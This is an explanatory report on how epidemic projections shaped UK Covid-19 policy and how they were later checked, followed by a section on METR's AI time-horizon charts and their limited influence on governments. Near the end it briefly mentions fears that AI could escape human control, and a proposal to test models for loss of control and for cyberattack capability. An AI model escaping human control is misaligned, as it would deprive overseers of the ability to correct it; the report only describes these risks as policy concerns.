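The Omicron variant reached Britain in late November 2021. It spread much faster than earlier variants and infected many people who had been vaccinated or had already caught the virus. On 8 December the government announced its "Plan B" for England, which included working from home, wider mask rules and Covid passes for large events. Ministers then had to decide whether to add further restrictions before Christmas.

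Modellers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine published scenarios on 11 December in which England had 24,700 to 74,800 deaths by the end of April if the government did no more than Plan B. The range came from different assumptions about how well Omicron escaped immunity and how well boosters worked. All the scenarios assumed that Omicron was as severe as Delta, the variant it was replacing. A week later SPI-M-O published a range of 600 to 6,000 deaths a day at the peak.

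The cabinet met on 20 December and added no restrictions in England, though it kept the option open. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland tightened their rules after Christmas. Daily deaths in England peaked below 300, less than half the lowest figure in SPI-M-O's range.

The modellers' record looks better on total deaths. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reports over 30,000 deaths with COVID-19 in the UK from November 2021 to June 2022. England has about 84% of the UK's population, so its share would be roughly 25,000. That is close to the total in the lowest London scenario and about a third of the total in the highest, though it covers a longer period than the scenarios did.

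The missing assumption caused a public row. On 18 December Fraser Nelson, editor of The Spectator, asked Graham Medley on Twitter why no scenario assumed a milder Omicron. Early reports from South Africa suggested that it was milder, and analysts at the bank JPMorgan had already adjusted the London model to reflect this, which produced a much smaller peak in hospital numbers. Medley, who still co-chaired SPI-M-O, answered that modellers generally model what policy teams ask for, after discussing what those teams need. He said that a scenario in which nothing has to be done does not help anyone make a decision.

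Nelson took this as an admission that ministers saw only the scenarios that called for restrictions, without being told how likely they were. Medley's answer makes sense for hospital planners, but ministers weighing a lockdown have to consider the chance that it will be unnecessary, and they can't do that if the modellers leave out the scenarios in which it isn't needed. In mid-December nobody knew how severe Omicron would be in Britain, whose population was much older than South Africa's. But the modellers could have said that a variant half as severe would roughly halve the projected admissions and deaths, which is the kind of explanation Ferguson regretted leaving out of Report 9.

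On 23 December the UK Health Security Agency estimated that someone with Omicron was 50 to 70% less likely to be admitted to hospital than someone with Delta. The cabinet was partly lucky, because it had made its choice three days earlier. Hallett judges the decisions of late 2021 by what ministers could have known. Advisers had repeatedly named a variant that escaped immunity as the biggest strategic risk, but there were no detailed plans for one. She thinks the consequences would have been "disastrous" if Omicron had been as severe as earlier variants.

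### What had changed since March 2020

By the autumn of 2020 ministers had seen what a lockdown did to schools, jobs and mental health. Whitty warned of these harms at the September briefing, a few minutes after Vallance showed the chart of doubling cases. In late October, Johnson asked in a note on a briefing paper, later published by BBC News, what good it did to shrink the economy when nobody knew how often the country would have to do it again. This was a good question, but none of the charts included the information needed to answer it.

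Stringer called the advice "lopsided" because the government put numbers on COVID-19 deaths but not on the damage from restrictions. Whitty replied that much of the harm people blamed on lockdowns, such as delayed cancer treatment, would get worse if hospitals filled with COVID-19 patients. He accepted that the long-term economic harm counted against restrictions. Vallance said that weighing the harm from the virus against the harm from restrictions was the Cabinet Office's job, and that he could not arrange for its economic analysis to be published.

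The advice was also less united. The meeting on 20 September included Carl Heneghan and Sunetra Gupta of Oxford, who opposed another national lockdown, as well as McLean and Edmunds, who wanted fast action. SAGE's position had changed little, but Johnson could now find academic support for either course. His officials despaired of the result. On 14 October Simon Case, the cabinet secretary, wrote that "If we were going hard, that decision was needed weeks ago", though he later told the inquiry that he regretted expressing his frustrations about Johnson. Johnson has called the inquiry's report "muddled", according to Newswav's *Johnson says Covid inquiry that criticised chaos in his government muddled*.

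In December 2021 about 100 Conservative MPs voted against their own government's Covid passes. By then sceptics could also cite past projections against the modellers, including the 4,000 curve and Ferguson's remark in July 2021 that 100,000 cases a day were "almost inevitable" once England reopened, which he made shortly before cases fell. Revelations about parties in Downing Street had also made it harder for Johnson to ask people to stay at home. The inquiry found that people reported following the rules less that Christmas because of these revelations, according to Newswav's *Covid chaos in Boris Johnson’s government led to 23,000 deaths*.

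Ministers did not act any faster once they had better data. In March they had relied on an incomplete list of hospital patients. By September the Office for National Statistics was testing a random sample of the population, so everyone could see infections rising weeks before hospitals filled up. Hallett calls the repeated delay "inexcusable" partly for this reason. The same data made it easy to spot a bad chart. Howdon and Heneghan showed within two days that the 4,000 curve was already wrong, whereas in March 2020 hardly anyone outside SAGE could have checked a projection against the number of people who were ill.

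## How the projections were checked afterwards

Report 9 was harder to check in March 2020 than the 4,000 curve was that autumn, because Ferguson's team had not published its program and there were few data to compare the projections with. Over the next months and years, some researchers reran the code, others varied its inputs to see how much the results changed, and others compared the projections with events. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, because even a program without errors gives wrong answers if its inputs are wrong.

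### Whether the code worked

*Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) quotes Ferguson's remark that CovidSim's code was "all in my head, completely undocumented". The paper treats a simulation as an engineered product that its makers should specify and test, and says they should justify using an influenza model for a different disease. It excuses the Imperial team because the team had a tight deadline.

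The team did not release the original code. It worked with Microsoft, GitHub and a Royal Society initiative to rewrite the program, and published the new version in the spring. On 6 May, about seven weeks after Report 9, the software engineer Derek Jones asked a mailing list of safety engineers to help review it (*Accuracy of COVID modeling code*, 2020). He had had little luck finding reviewers for earlier models. Engineers who read the code called it "horrible" and "a buggy mess", according to Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020). Untidy code is more likely to contain errors and is harder for outsiders to check, but untidiness doesn't show whether the results are wrong.

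Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, ran the new version of the code to check whether it reproduced the results in Report 9. He had co-founded Codecheck, a project that does such checks on other researchers' programs, and it published his certificate on 29 May (CODECHECK, 2020). His results were identical to those from Ferguson's own runs of the new version, and mostly within 5% of the numbers in Report 9. The University of Cambridge stressed that he had not reviewed the epidemiology.

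Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), four physicists and computer scientists at Edinburgh, also reran the scenarios and averaged ten runs. Their paper, *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, explains that the new version used different population data and assigned people to schools and workplaces by another method. Small differences were therefore to be expected.

Eglen's check could not show what the original program had done. A European team was able to run that program, according to *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions*, a summary from CWI, a mathematics and computing institute in Amsterdam. The team reproduced Report 9's results exactly, but only on Microsoft's cloud service and not on a Linux machine. Good software should give the same results on both, but the team did not look for the cause of the difference because Imperial no longer supported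 that version.

Rerunning a program also repeats its mistakes, so Eglen's method would have missed an error that Rice and colleagues found. The input file meant to add school and university closures to the best mitigation package did not close the universities, so the 105,000 extra deaths that Report 9 projected apparently came from closing schools alone.

The report is very unlikely to contain an error large enough to overturn its main conclusion, because a separate model from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and simple arithmetic both support that conclusion.

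### How far the results moved with the inputs

CovidSim has 940 input parameters, though many, such as those for vaccination, were not used in the COVID-19 runs. With advice from Imperial, the CWI team tried varying 60 and settled on the 19 that seemed to matter most. The team gave each a plausible range and treated every value in that range as equally likely. It then ran the program 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios, both combining school closures, case isolation, household quarantine and general distancing.

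In the first scenario, R0 was 2.4 and distancing resumed whenever weekly intensive care cases reached 60. Report 9 had projected 8,700 deaths for this scenario. The 3,000 runs averaged almost twice that, and a few gave five or six times as many. The projected deaths varied about three times as much as the inputs, relative to their averages. In the second scenario, with an R0 of 2.6 and a trigger of 400 cases, they varied twice as much as the inputs.

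Exponential growth explains much of this. Infections that double every four days multiply by 128 in four weeks. If they grow 10% faster, they multiply by 208, so a 10% error in the growth rate becomes an error of over 60% in the number of infections.

Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in the first scenario and two thirds in the second: the effectiveness of social distancing, the delay before infected people isolated themselves, and the latent period, which is the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. The first two describe how people behave, which Imperial had largely had to guess. The inputs for the model's detailed geography had little effect.

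A minister who saw only the standard projection for the second scenario would have expected about 50,000 deaths after 600 days. With other plausible inputs, the model projected that many in under 200 days under the same policy. Even this range was too narrow, because the CWI team kept R0 and the triggers fixed within each scenario. The results are a good reason to distrust any single number from Report 9's suppression table, but not its claim that mitigation would overwhelm hospitals.

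Chance affected the projections less than the inputs did. Rice and colleagues found that model runs with identical inputs but different random numbers varied by about 5% in total deaths and about five days in the date of the peak, though the timing for a single town varied by months.

They also worked out why closing schools raised deaths in the mitigation scenarios. Closures greatly reduced the first wave. When schools reopened, a second wave spread among younger people while those over 70 were still keeping their distance. Many people were still infectious when the restrictions on the over-70s ended, so a third wave reached that group. Raising the infection rate at home to an extreme level made hardly any difference, which suggests that the extra deaths were not caused by children infecting their grandparents at home.

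Rice and colleagues concluded that a broad lockdown would relieve intensive care but lead to more deaths in the long run. This holds in their model because every mitigation scenario ends with widespread infection and no vaccine. But Britain authorised its first vaccine in December 2020, which made postponed infections much less likely to cause deaths. When the paper appeared in October 2020, one expert told the Science Media Centre that people might apply its finding about university closures to the wave then under way, in which universities seemed to be hotspots.

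### Comparison with the first wave

The best later estimates of Report 9's inputs come from another Imperial team, which included Ferguson and so was not independent. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, modelled the epidemic in each of England's seven health service regions. They fitted their model to deaths, hospital records, test results and antibody surveys, all of which were scarce when Report 9 came out.

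| Quantity | Report 9 | Knock and colleagues, England |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 2.4 (range 2.0 to 2.6) | 2.8 (2.5 to 3.3) |
| IFR | 0.9% | 1.00% at the start of the first wave, 0.79% at the end |
| Infected people who need hospital care | 4.4% | 2.55% (2.17 to 3.04%) |

The estimate of the infection fatality ratio, the most disputed input in March, was about right. The actual ratio fell during the first wave as doctors learned to treat the disease and hospitals came under less pressure.

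Report 9's growth rate was too low. With its average of 6.5 days between one infection and the next, infections multiply by about 43 in four weeks at an R0 of 2.4, and by about 114 at an R0 of 3. Rice and colleagues found that CovidSim matched the recorded deaths best with an R0 between 3 and 3.5 and an earlier start to the epidemic. They say the model would have forecast well with those values, but nobody had them in March. They had also set the simulation to reach about 15,600 deaths by 9 April, and they acknowledge that other adjustments could have fitted the data as well. So the match shows that CovidSim could reproduce the first wave, which is easier than predicting it.

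Intensive care demand is harder to check. Rice and colleagues could not compare the model with critical care occupancy because NHS England stopped publishing those figures in March 2020. But we can redo Report 9's calculation with the later hospital figure. If 2.55% of infected people needed a hospital bed and 30% of those patients still needed critical care, demand per infection would be 42% lower than the report assumed. The number of critical care beds needed under the best mitigation policy would then fall from 60,000 to about 35,000, which is still seven times the expected supply.

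The suppression scenarios projected too few deaths. According to CWI, the scenarios closest to what the government did projected about half the deaths that occurred. Britain had started suppression later in its epidemic than in any of these scenarios.

Report 9's broader expectations about suppression were more accurate. Knock and colleagues estimate that R had fallen to 0.68 by the middle of the first lockdown, about three quarters below its starting value. Infections then returned as restrictions ended, and R was above 1 in every region by mid-August. By December only about 8% of people in the South West and 22% in London had caught the virus, so immunity cannot explain why the first wave ended.

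It remained doubtful whether a country could suppress the virus without a full lockdown. Knock and colleagues found that the local restrictions of October 2020 did not bring R below 1. The November lockdown, which left schools open, reduced R to 0.88, but they estimated that R would have been about 1.05 without immunity from the first wave.

The projection of 510,000 deaths cannot be checked this way, because it was for a country where nobody reacted to the epidemic. The most one can do is repeat the calculation with better inputs. If 81% of Great Britain's 65 million people caught the virus, the two fatality ratios in the table would give between 416,000 and 527,000 deaths. This supports the arithmetic but does not show how many infections frightened people would have avoided on their own.

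### Sweden as a partial test

Sweden had no lockdown in the spring of 2020, so it offers some evidence on that question. Shops, restaurants and schools for younger children stayed open, and the government relied mostly on advice. But it banned gatherings of more than 50 people, moved older students to distance learning and stopped visits to care homes. Sweden therefore shows what happened under fairly mild measures rather than under none.

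With Report 9's inputs, an unchecked epidemic would have killed about 75,000 of Sweden's 10.3 million people. In April 2020 a group that included researchers at Uppsala University projected about 96,000 deaths under Sweden's actual policy, with demand for intensive care peaking at over 40 times normal capacity. By the end of July, Sweden had recorded fewer than 6,000 deaths.

Opponents of lockdowns often cite the 96,000 as a failed Imperial forecast. Ferguson has correctly answered that the Uppsala group did not use his model, although the group based its own model on his team's earlier work. The failure is still relevant to Report 9's no-action scenario, because one likely reason for it is that Swedes cut their contacts much more than the modellers expected under such a mild policy.

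Sweden's hospitals did not collapse, so a country could stop the first wave from growing without ordering everyone to stay at home. But Sweden's death rate by the summer was more than ten times Norway's, and Britain had a larger epidemic when it acted, so Britain may still have needed a lockdown.

Sweden was also a difficult case for a later Imperial model, which estimated how much each type of measure had reduced transmission in 11 European countries. The model attributed most of the reduction to lockdowns, but transmission fell in Sweden without one. For Sweden, it attributed the fall to the ban on public events, a measure it estimated to be much less effective elsewhere. Swedish researchers argue in Lund University's *Model used to evaluate lockdowns was flawed* that the model had fundamental shortcomings and could not support its published conclusions.

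### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

How much people had changed their behaviour before the lockdown also matters for the most quoted number in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's November 2025 report. According to its executive summary, modelling "has established" that if a mandatory lockdown had begun on or immediately after 16 March 2020, deaths in England up to 1 July would have been 48% lower, a difference of about 23,000.

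The figure comes from a model by Knock and colleagues. They estimated 48,600 deaths in the first wave, and 25,600 if the lockdown had come a week earlier. The second estimate has a 95% range of 15,900 to 38,400, so locking down a week earlier could have saved anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives. They estimated 132,800 deaths if the lockdown had come a week later.

A separate study, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, found a larger effect. It estimated that if all the measures had come a week earlier, England would have had about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June and could have ended its lockdown after 35 days instead of 69. Both studies found that a week's delay greatly increased deaths, but their central estimates differ by nearly half.

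In February 2026 the statistics regulator objected that the Inquiry's phrases "established" and "would have been reduced" overstated how certain the result was (Humpherson, 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*). Humpherson had also confirmed with Ferguson that the model moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier along with the lockdown. The 23,000 figure therefore measures the effect of starting the whole sequence on 9 March, whereas the summary implied that it measured the effect of making the rules compulsory on 16 March.

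The difference could be large. Suppose infections double every four days until 16 March, and a lockdown reduces R to 0.68. The benefit of locking down on 16 March instead of 23 March then depends on what voluntary measures would have achieved in the week between:

| Infections from 16 to 23 March without a lockdown | Reduction in the first wave from locking down on 16 March |
|---|---|
| Keep doubling every four days | 70% |
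| Double every eight days | 51% |
| Stop growing | 24% |

This calculation ignores immunity and regional differences, so the percentages are only illustrative. In this calculation, an earlier lockdown would have saved lives in every case, but perhaps only a third as many if the advice of 16 March had already stopped the growth.

Vallance now thinks infections had probably peaked before the lockdown, and there is some evidence for this. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2025) points out that deaths, intensive care occupancy and ventilator use had all peaked by 10 April. Those who died did so about 19 days after infection on average, which would put the peak of infections at 22 March or earlier, just before the lockdown. But this timing is not precise enough to settle the matter, because the delay varies widely from person to person, and deaths peak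 sooner than the average delay would suggest when infections drop suddenly.

*Estimating time-dependent contact*, a study of the island of Ireland, found the same problem in a later wave. In most of its scenarios, starting a lockdown one or two weeks earlier would have substantially reduced hospital admissions. But starting the second lockdown a week earlier made no clear difference, and people's contacts were already falling before it began.

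Carl Heneghan, who had opposed another national lockdown in September 2020, and Tom Jefferson criticised the Inquiry's number in February 2026. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports their argument that the Inquiry had presented a modelled scenario as historical fact, even though the same report criticised ministers for confusing scenarios with forecasts. They also objected that the model combined legal restrictions with voluntary changes in behaviour, which people had begun to make before 23 March. Both objections are sound, and the regulator had made similar ones a few days earlier. They were wrong to claim that the modelling was not a peer-reviewed study in a scientific journal, since Knock and colleagues published it in *Science Translational Medicine* in 2021.

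Other critics reject the idea that a week could matter so much. UnHerd (2025) cites a meta-analysis of earlier studies, which found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. It also cites a study that found no fewer excess deaths in countries that acted earlier. If people were already doing most of what a lockdown required voluntarily, its additional effect could indeed be small. But an average across many countries is a poor guide to one week in England when infections were doubling about every four days. It is also hard to separate the effects of an early lockdown from the reasons for it when comparing countries, because governments tend to act sooner when they face a worse outbreak.

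The Inquiry's secretary, Connah (2026), accepted in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* that "established" was too definitive and noted that the full report had said an earlier lockdown "could have" saved 23,000 lives. He promised stronger checks on statistics in later summaries. But he maintained that Hallett's conclusion about timing was based on all the evidence, and that the regulator's point about voluntary measures "does not change the position". That point does change what the 23,000 refers to, though it may not affect the conclusion that England acted too late.

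The figure also covers only the first wave. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the Inquiry did not find that an earlier lockdown would have lowered the UK's total of 227,000 deaths for the whole pandemic. Knock and colleagues warned that a smaller first wave could have led to a larger second one, unless the government also acted earlier in the autumn.

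### The Inquiry's recommendations on advice

The Inquiry made 19 recommendations, several of them about scientific advice. The government's answer, which the minister Darren Jones (2026) announced to Parliament on 25 March, broadly accepts them. Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026) sets out what it will do:

| Recommendation | Government's response |
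|---|---|
| Invite representatives of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to SAGE from the start of an emergency | Already in the guidance, with their chief scientific advisers attending as observers unless given a fuller role |
| Keep a register of experts and refresh it through open calls | A register exists; new selection processes in 2026, with open calls a longer-term ambition |
| Publish scientific, economic and social advice, and the minutes of expert groups, as early as possible | SAGE papers and minutes to appear "as and when appropriate" |
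| Give advisers clear terms, support, security advice and pay for time away from their jobs | Revised terms by 2027, with guidance on when to compensate their employers |

Of the recommendations, publishing advice would have made the biggest difference to the projections. SAGE did not start publishing its advice until 29 May 2020, more than two months after the lockdown. Earlier publication would have let outside researchers examine the assumptions about hospital demand in early March, when the government was still planning for mitigation. Including economic advice would also answer Graham Stringer's complaint that the advice was lopsided.

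The government kept a wide exception. It says full disclosure may be unwise when "novel aspects of the emergency" mean that sharing advice could do harm, and it leaves that judgement to the ministers of the day. But outside checks are especially useful in a new kind of emergency, because the official advisers are then most likely to have poor data and untested assumptions. The recommendation also covers only advice and minutes, so it would not require modellers to release their code or to show how much their results change when the inputs change.

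## AI capability charts and what governments did with them, 2025 to 2026

The AI chart that people most often compare to an early epidemic curve comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2023 to test leading AI models independently of the companies that build them. The chart plots each model's time horizon against its release date. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star, said the chart had become an industry-wide obsession by April 2026. The chart's effect on governments is much harder to establish.

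### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the method. The paper used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a computer could score. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a financial testing program run 30 times faster on graphics chips takes about eight hours.

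METR timed skilled people, most of them outside professionals, on the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 21 of the tasks it had to estimate the time instead. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. From these results, the researchers fitted a curve for each model that gives its chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), an S-shaped function that equals one half when x is zero. The chance of success is therefore 50% when t = h, so h is the model's time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

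Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 59 minutes, but it succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 1, which simplifies the formula to p = h/(h + t). The model would then succeed about 11% of the time on an eight-hour task, and a model with twice the time horizon would succeed about 20% of the time. A doubling on the chart therefore does not mean that AI has become twice as good at everything.

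Finally, the researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons. On that line, the horizons doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, between 2019 and early 2025 (95% range 171 to 249 days). If the trend continued, models would be able to do month-long tasks (167 working hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it updates the chart, corrects some common misreadings. A time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work alone, and AI models usually finish a task several times faster than a person. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task at its time horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were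 new to each project, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a freelancer or a new employee two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

### From seven months to 3.6

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The first four rows below show some of these estimates. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

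| Model | Released | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days on the new tasks, compared with 165 days on the old ones. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days. Part of the apparent acceleration came from the change of tasks, which lowered the estimate for this version of GPT-4 by 35% and raised that for GPT-5 by 55%.

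METR was also running out of tasks that were hard enough. Only 31 of the 228 took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In February the journalist Derek Thompson reported METR's figure for Anthropic's latest model as more than 14 hours. Cotra gave a figure of about 12 hours two days after METR corrected an error in its calculations, which may explain the difference. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it. On 8 May METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

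METR published results on new, harder tasks on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours. At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3 times when they double every seven months. At the faster pace, models would reach a time horizon of one working month around autumn 2027, more than a year before the earliest date in the original projection.

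Cotra's forecasts show how easily a single point on the chart can sway an expert. In January 2026 she predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. After the February result, she thought this was much too low. The best figure in November was 27 hours, close to her original prediction, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

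The rate of growth is better established than the time horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, allowed for errors in the human completion times, including those from failed attempts and guesses. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's timings were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

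An error of that size matters less for planning than it seems. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which models reach a given time horizon by about four months. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is much wider, from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is equivalent to about 13 months of progress.

However, equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could account for some of the quick progress after GPT-4, but not for the progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, which was entirely above 30 minutes. The time horizons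 of those two models imply a doubling time of about 3.7 months.

A larger uncertainty is whether success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), compared extrapolations of the chart with data OpenAI and Google had published on their own use of AI. Extrapolating to September 2026 gave a task length of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

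Part of that gap may come from whose time is measured. Kwa and colleagues had found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's maintainers to fix problems in its code. Naam was also testing projections based on another index of AI ability, and METR had not measured 26.7 hours at 80% success. If the gap stayed at a factor of 133 and the doubling time was 3.6 months, real work would lag about two years behind the extrapolation. But Naam argues that the gap is growing, in which case the steep line on the chart would be a poor guide to how quickly jobs or research will change.

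METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. At designing tests, though, newer models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it in a year.

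### Who compares AI to COVID-19

In a widely read blog post of September 2025, "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again", Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser wrote that talk of an AI bubble reminded him of the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, when politicians and journalists treated a pandemic as a remote possibility long after the trend had made its scale obvious. He extended METR's chart and predicted that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, but the estimate was for a 50% success rate and its confidence interval started well below eight hours.

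Marc Warner, who runs the AI company Faculty and had helped draw the whiteboard graphs for Johnson in March 2020, also made the comparison that autumn, in *Like Covid, we ignore AI exponentials at our peril*. He recalled that in February 2020 it had "seemed early to act", and worried that people were underestimating AI in the same way. He noted that GPT-2 could handle two-second tasks in 2019, while the models of 2025 could handle two-hour tasks.

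He had argued for a lockdown, but his recommendations on AI were mild, and he did not ask the government to do anything about it. He wanted businesses to work out which parts of their work AI would soon take over, and to prepare as an island nation would for a rising sea. His company sells AI services to the businesses he was advising. His team had estimated that AI could automate 15-minute banking tasks by 2026 and four-hour ones by 2029, though he acknowledged that the trend worked best for well-defined tasks with plenty of data.

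By February 2026 the comparison had appeared in general news. A Sky News story on Coast FM, *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), reported that many people in tech likened AI to the pandemic because doubling looks small at first and then enormous. A British entrepreneur described the pattern as "Nothing, nothing, nothing, everything". The story claimed that AI was getting "twice as good" every seven months, which is one easy way to misread the chart. But it also explained that a business could not rely on a system that fails half the time, and quoted METR's Joel Becker as saying he was "increasingly nervous" about the measurements.

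Some writers accuse governments of failing to see the trend but do not mention COVID-19. Fox wrote *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, in early 2026 after failing to find a simple one. He recommended the chart to any policymaker with time for only one indicator, and said no government was prepared for what it implied. FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) uses the image of beachgoers carrying on as usual while the sea draws back before a tsunami.

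Schrittwieser and Marc Warner both compare AI to February 2020, when people underestimated the virus. Neither says that a chart changed governments' minds in March. People who expect an AI chart to prompt governments to act are making a further claim, which Marc Warner's experience in Downing Street only partly supports, because his whiteboard also relied on hospital figures.

### Where governments have used such charts

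Officials have had many chances to see the chart. Fox calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write with the backing of about 30 governments. That report summarises evidence and does not recommend policies. Haggstrom, in *The situation we are in*, quotes a statement from inside METR that companies and governments were asking it for more assessments than it could do. These requests show that governments wanted METR's expertise, but not necessarily that its trend line had influenced them.

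The British government also has its own source of such curves, the AI Security Institute, which employs scientists to test new models. METR now runs its evaluations on software that the institute developed. In a December 2025 report on AI trends, the institute estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI models could complete was doubling about every eight months. A minister could therefore have learned of exponential progress from government staff without seeing METR's chart.

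The main AI laws do not use time horizons. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, before METR's chart existed. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. California passed SB 53, its law on advanced AI, six months after the chart appeared, and it also uses a threshold of computing operations, 10^26. The chart may have made some lawmakers feel more urgency about passing the law, but the law's wording shows no sign of this.

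A citation shows only that someone who worked on a document knew of the chart. To show that the chart changed a decision, one would need to know what officials had planned, when they saw the chart and what they then did differently. Becker gave a personal example, telling Sky News that he had stopped paying into a pension since understanding the trend in AI. Neither Fox nor Marc Warner names a government decision that changed similarly.

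There is therefore little evidence that METR's chart or a similar one has changed government policy, though such charts may still have had an effect. Historians can trace how Imperial's projections reached Downing Street because a public inquiry later collected the records. Similar records of how governments made their AI decisions in 2026 may stay private for years.

The chart has had more visible effects elsewhere. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called the chart "many people's first introduction" to the case that AI will matter a great deal. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best benchmark for predicting very capable AI. Sky News reported that markets were moving on small changes in assessments of AI. Thompson thinks this popularity has a drawback, because a measure that becomes a meme "gains in popularity what it forfeits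 in precision".

### What seems to have moved policymakers in 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an account of the change in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He writes that people in the industry had long seen where the trend was heading, but that AI looked to outsiders like "the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency", and most policymakers saw no reason to do more than leave it alone. He is referring mainly to the scaling laws, which relate a model's abilities to the computing power used to train it, so his account concerns arguments from exponential growth in general and not only METR's chart.

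He credits the change mostly to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that METR had struggled to measure. It showed that advanced AI could endanger the security of banks, infrastructure and governments, and he writes that many policymakers then became more open to acting. He welcomes an executive order from the Trump administration as a small step towards a larger role for government, but he thinks these early actions are at least a year behind the technology.

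Amodei has a stake in this debate. His company built Mythos Preview, wants rules that its competitors would also have to follow, and has promised money to promote its own proposals. But he had spent years basing his arguments on the exponential growth of AI capabilities, so his admission that this persuaded few policymakers is more believable than his praise for his own product. He is also describing officials' motives from the outside, and the people who wrote the executive order might give other reasons.

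He accepts that earlier hesitation was partly reasonable. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic itself thought that AI might one day help to make biological weapons or escape human control, but could not say how these dangers would appear or how to test for them. A trend line did not show this, and a law written too early might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. The company therefore first supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that required developers to disclose their safety procedures.

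By June 2026, Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. His proposal would require independent testers to check models above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A model's time horizon might help testers assess the last of these. Apart from that, the power to block a model would depend on evidence about specific harms, such as the evidence he says changed policymakers' minds about Mythos Preview.

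Rivalry with China is another motive. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, more than two years before METR published its chart, and the White House titled its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. An official who sees AI as a race with China can read a steep line as a reason to build faster, so proof that the chart influenced a government would not show that it made the government more cautious.

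## How AI trend charts differ from epidemic projections

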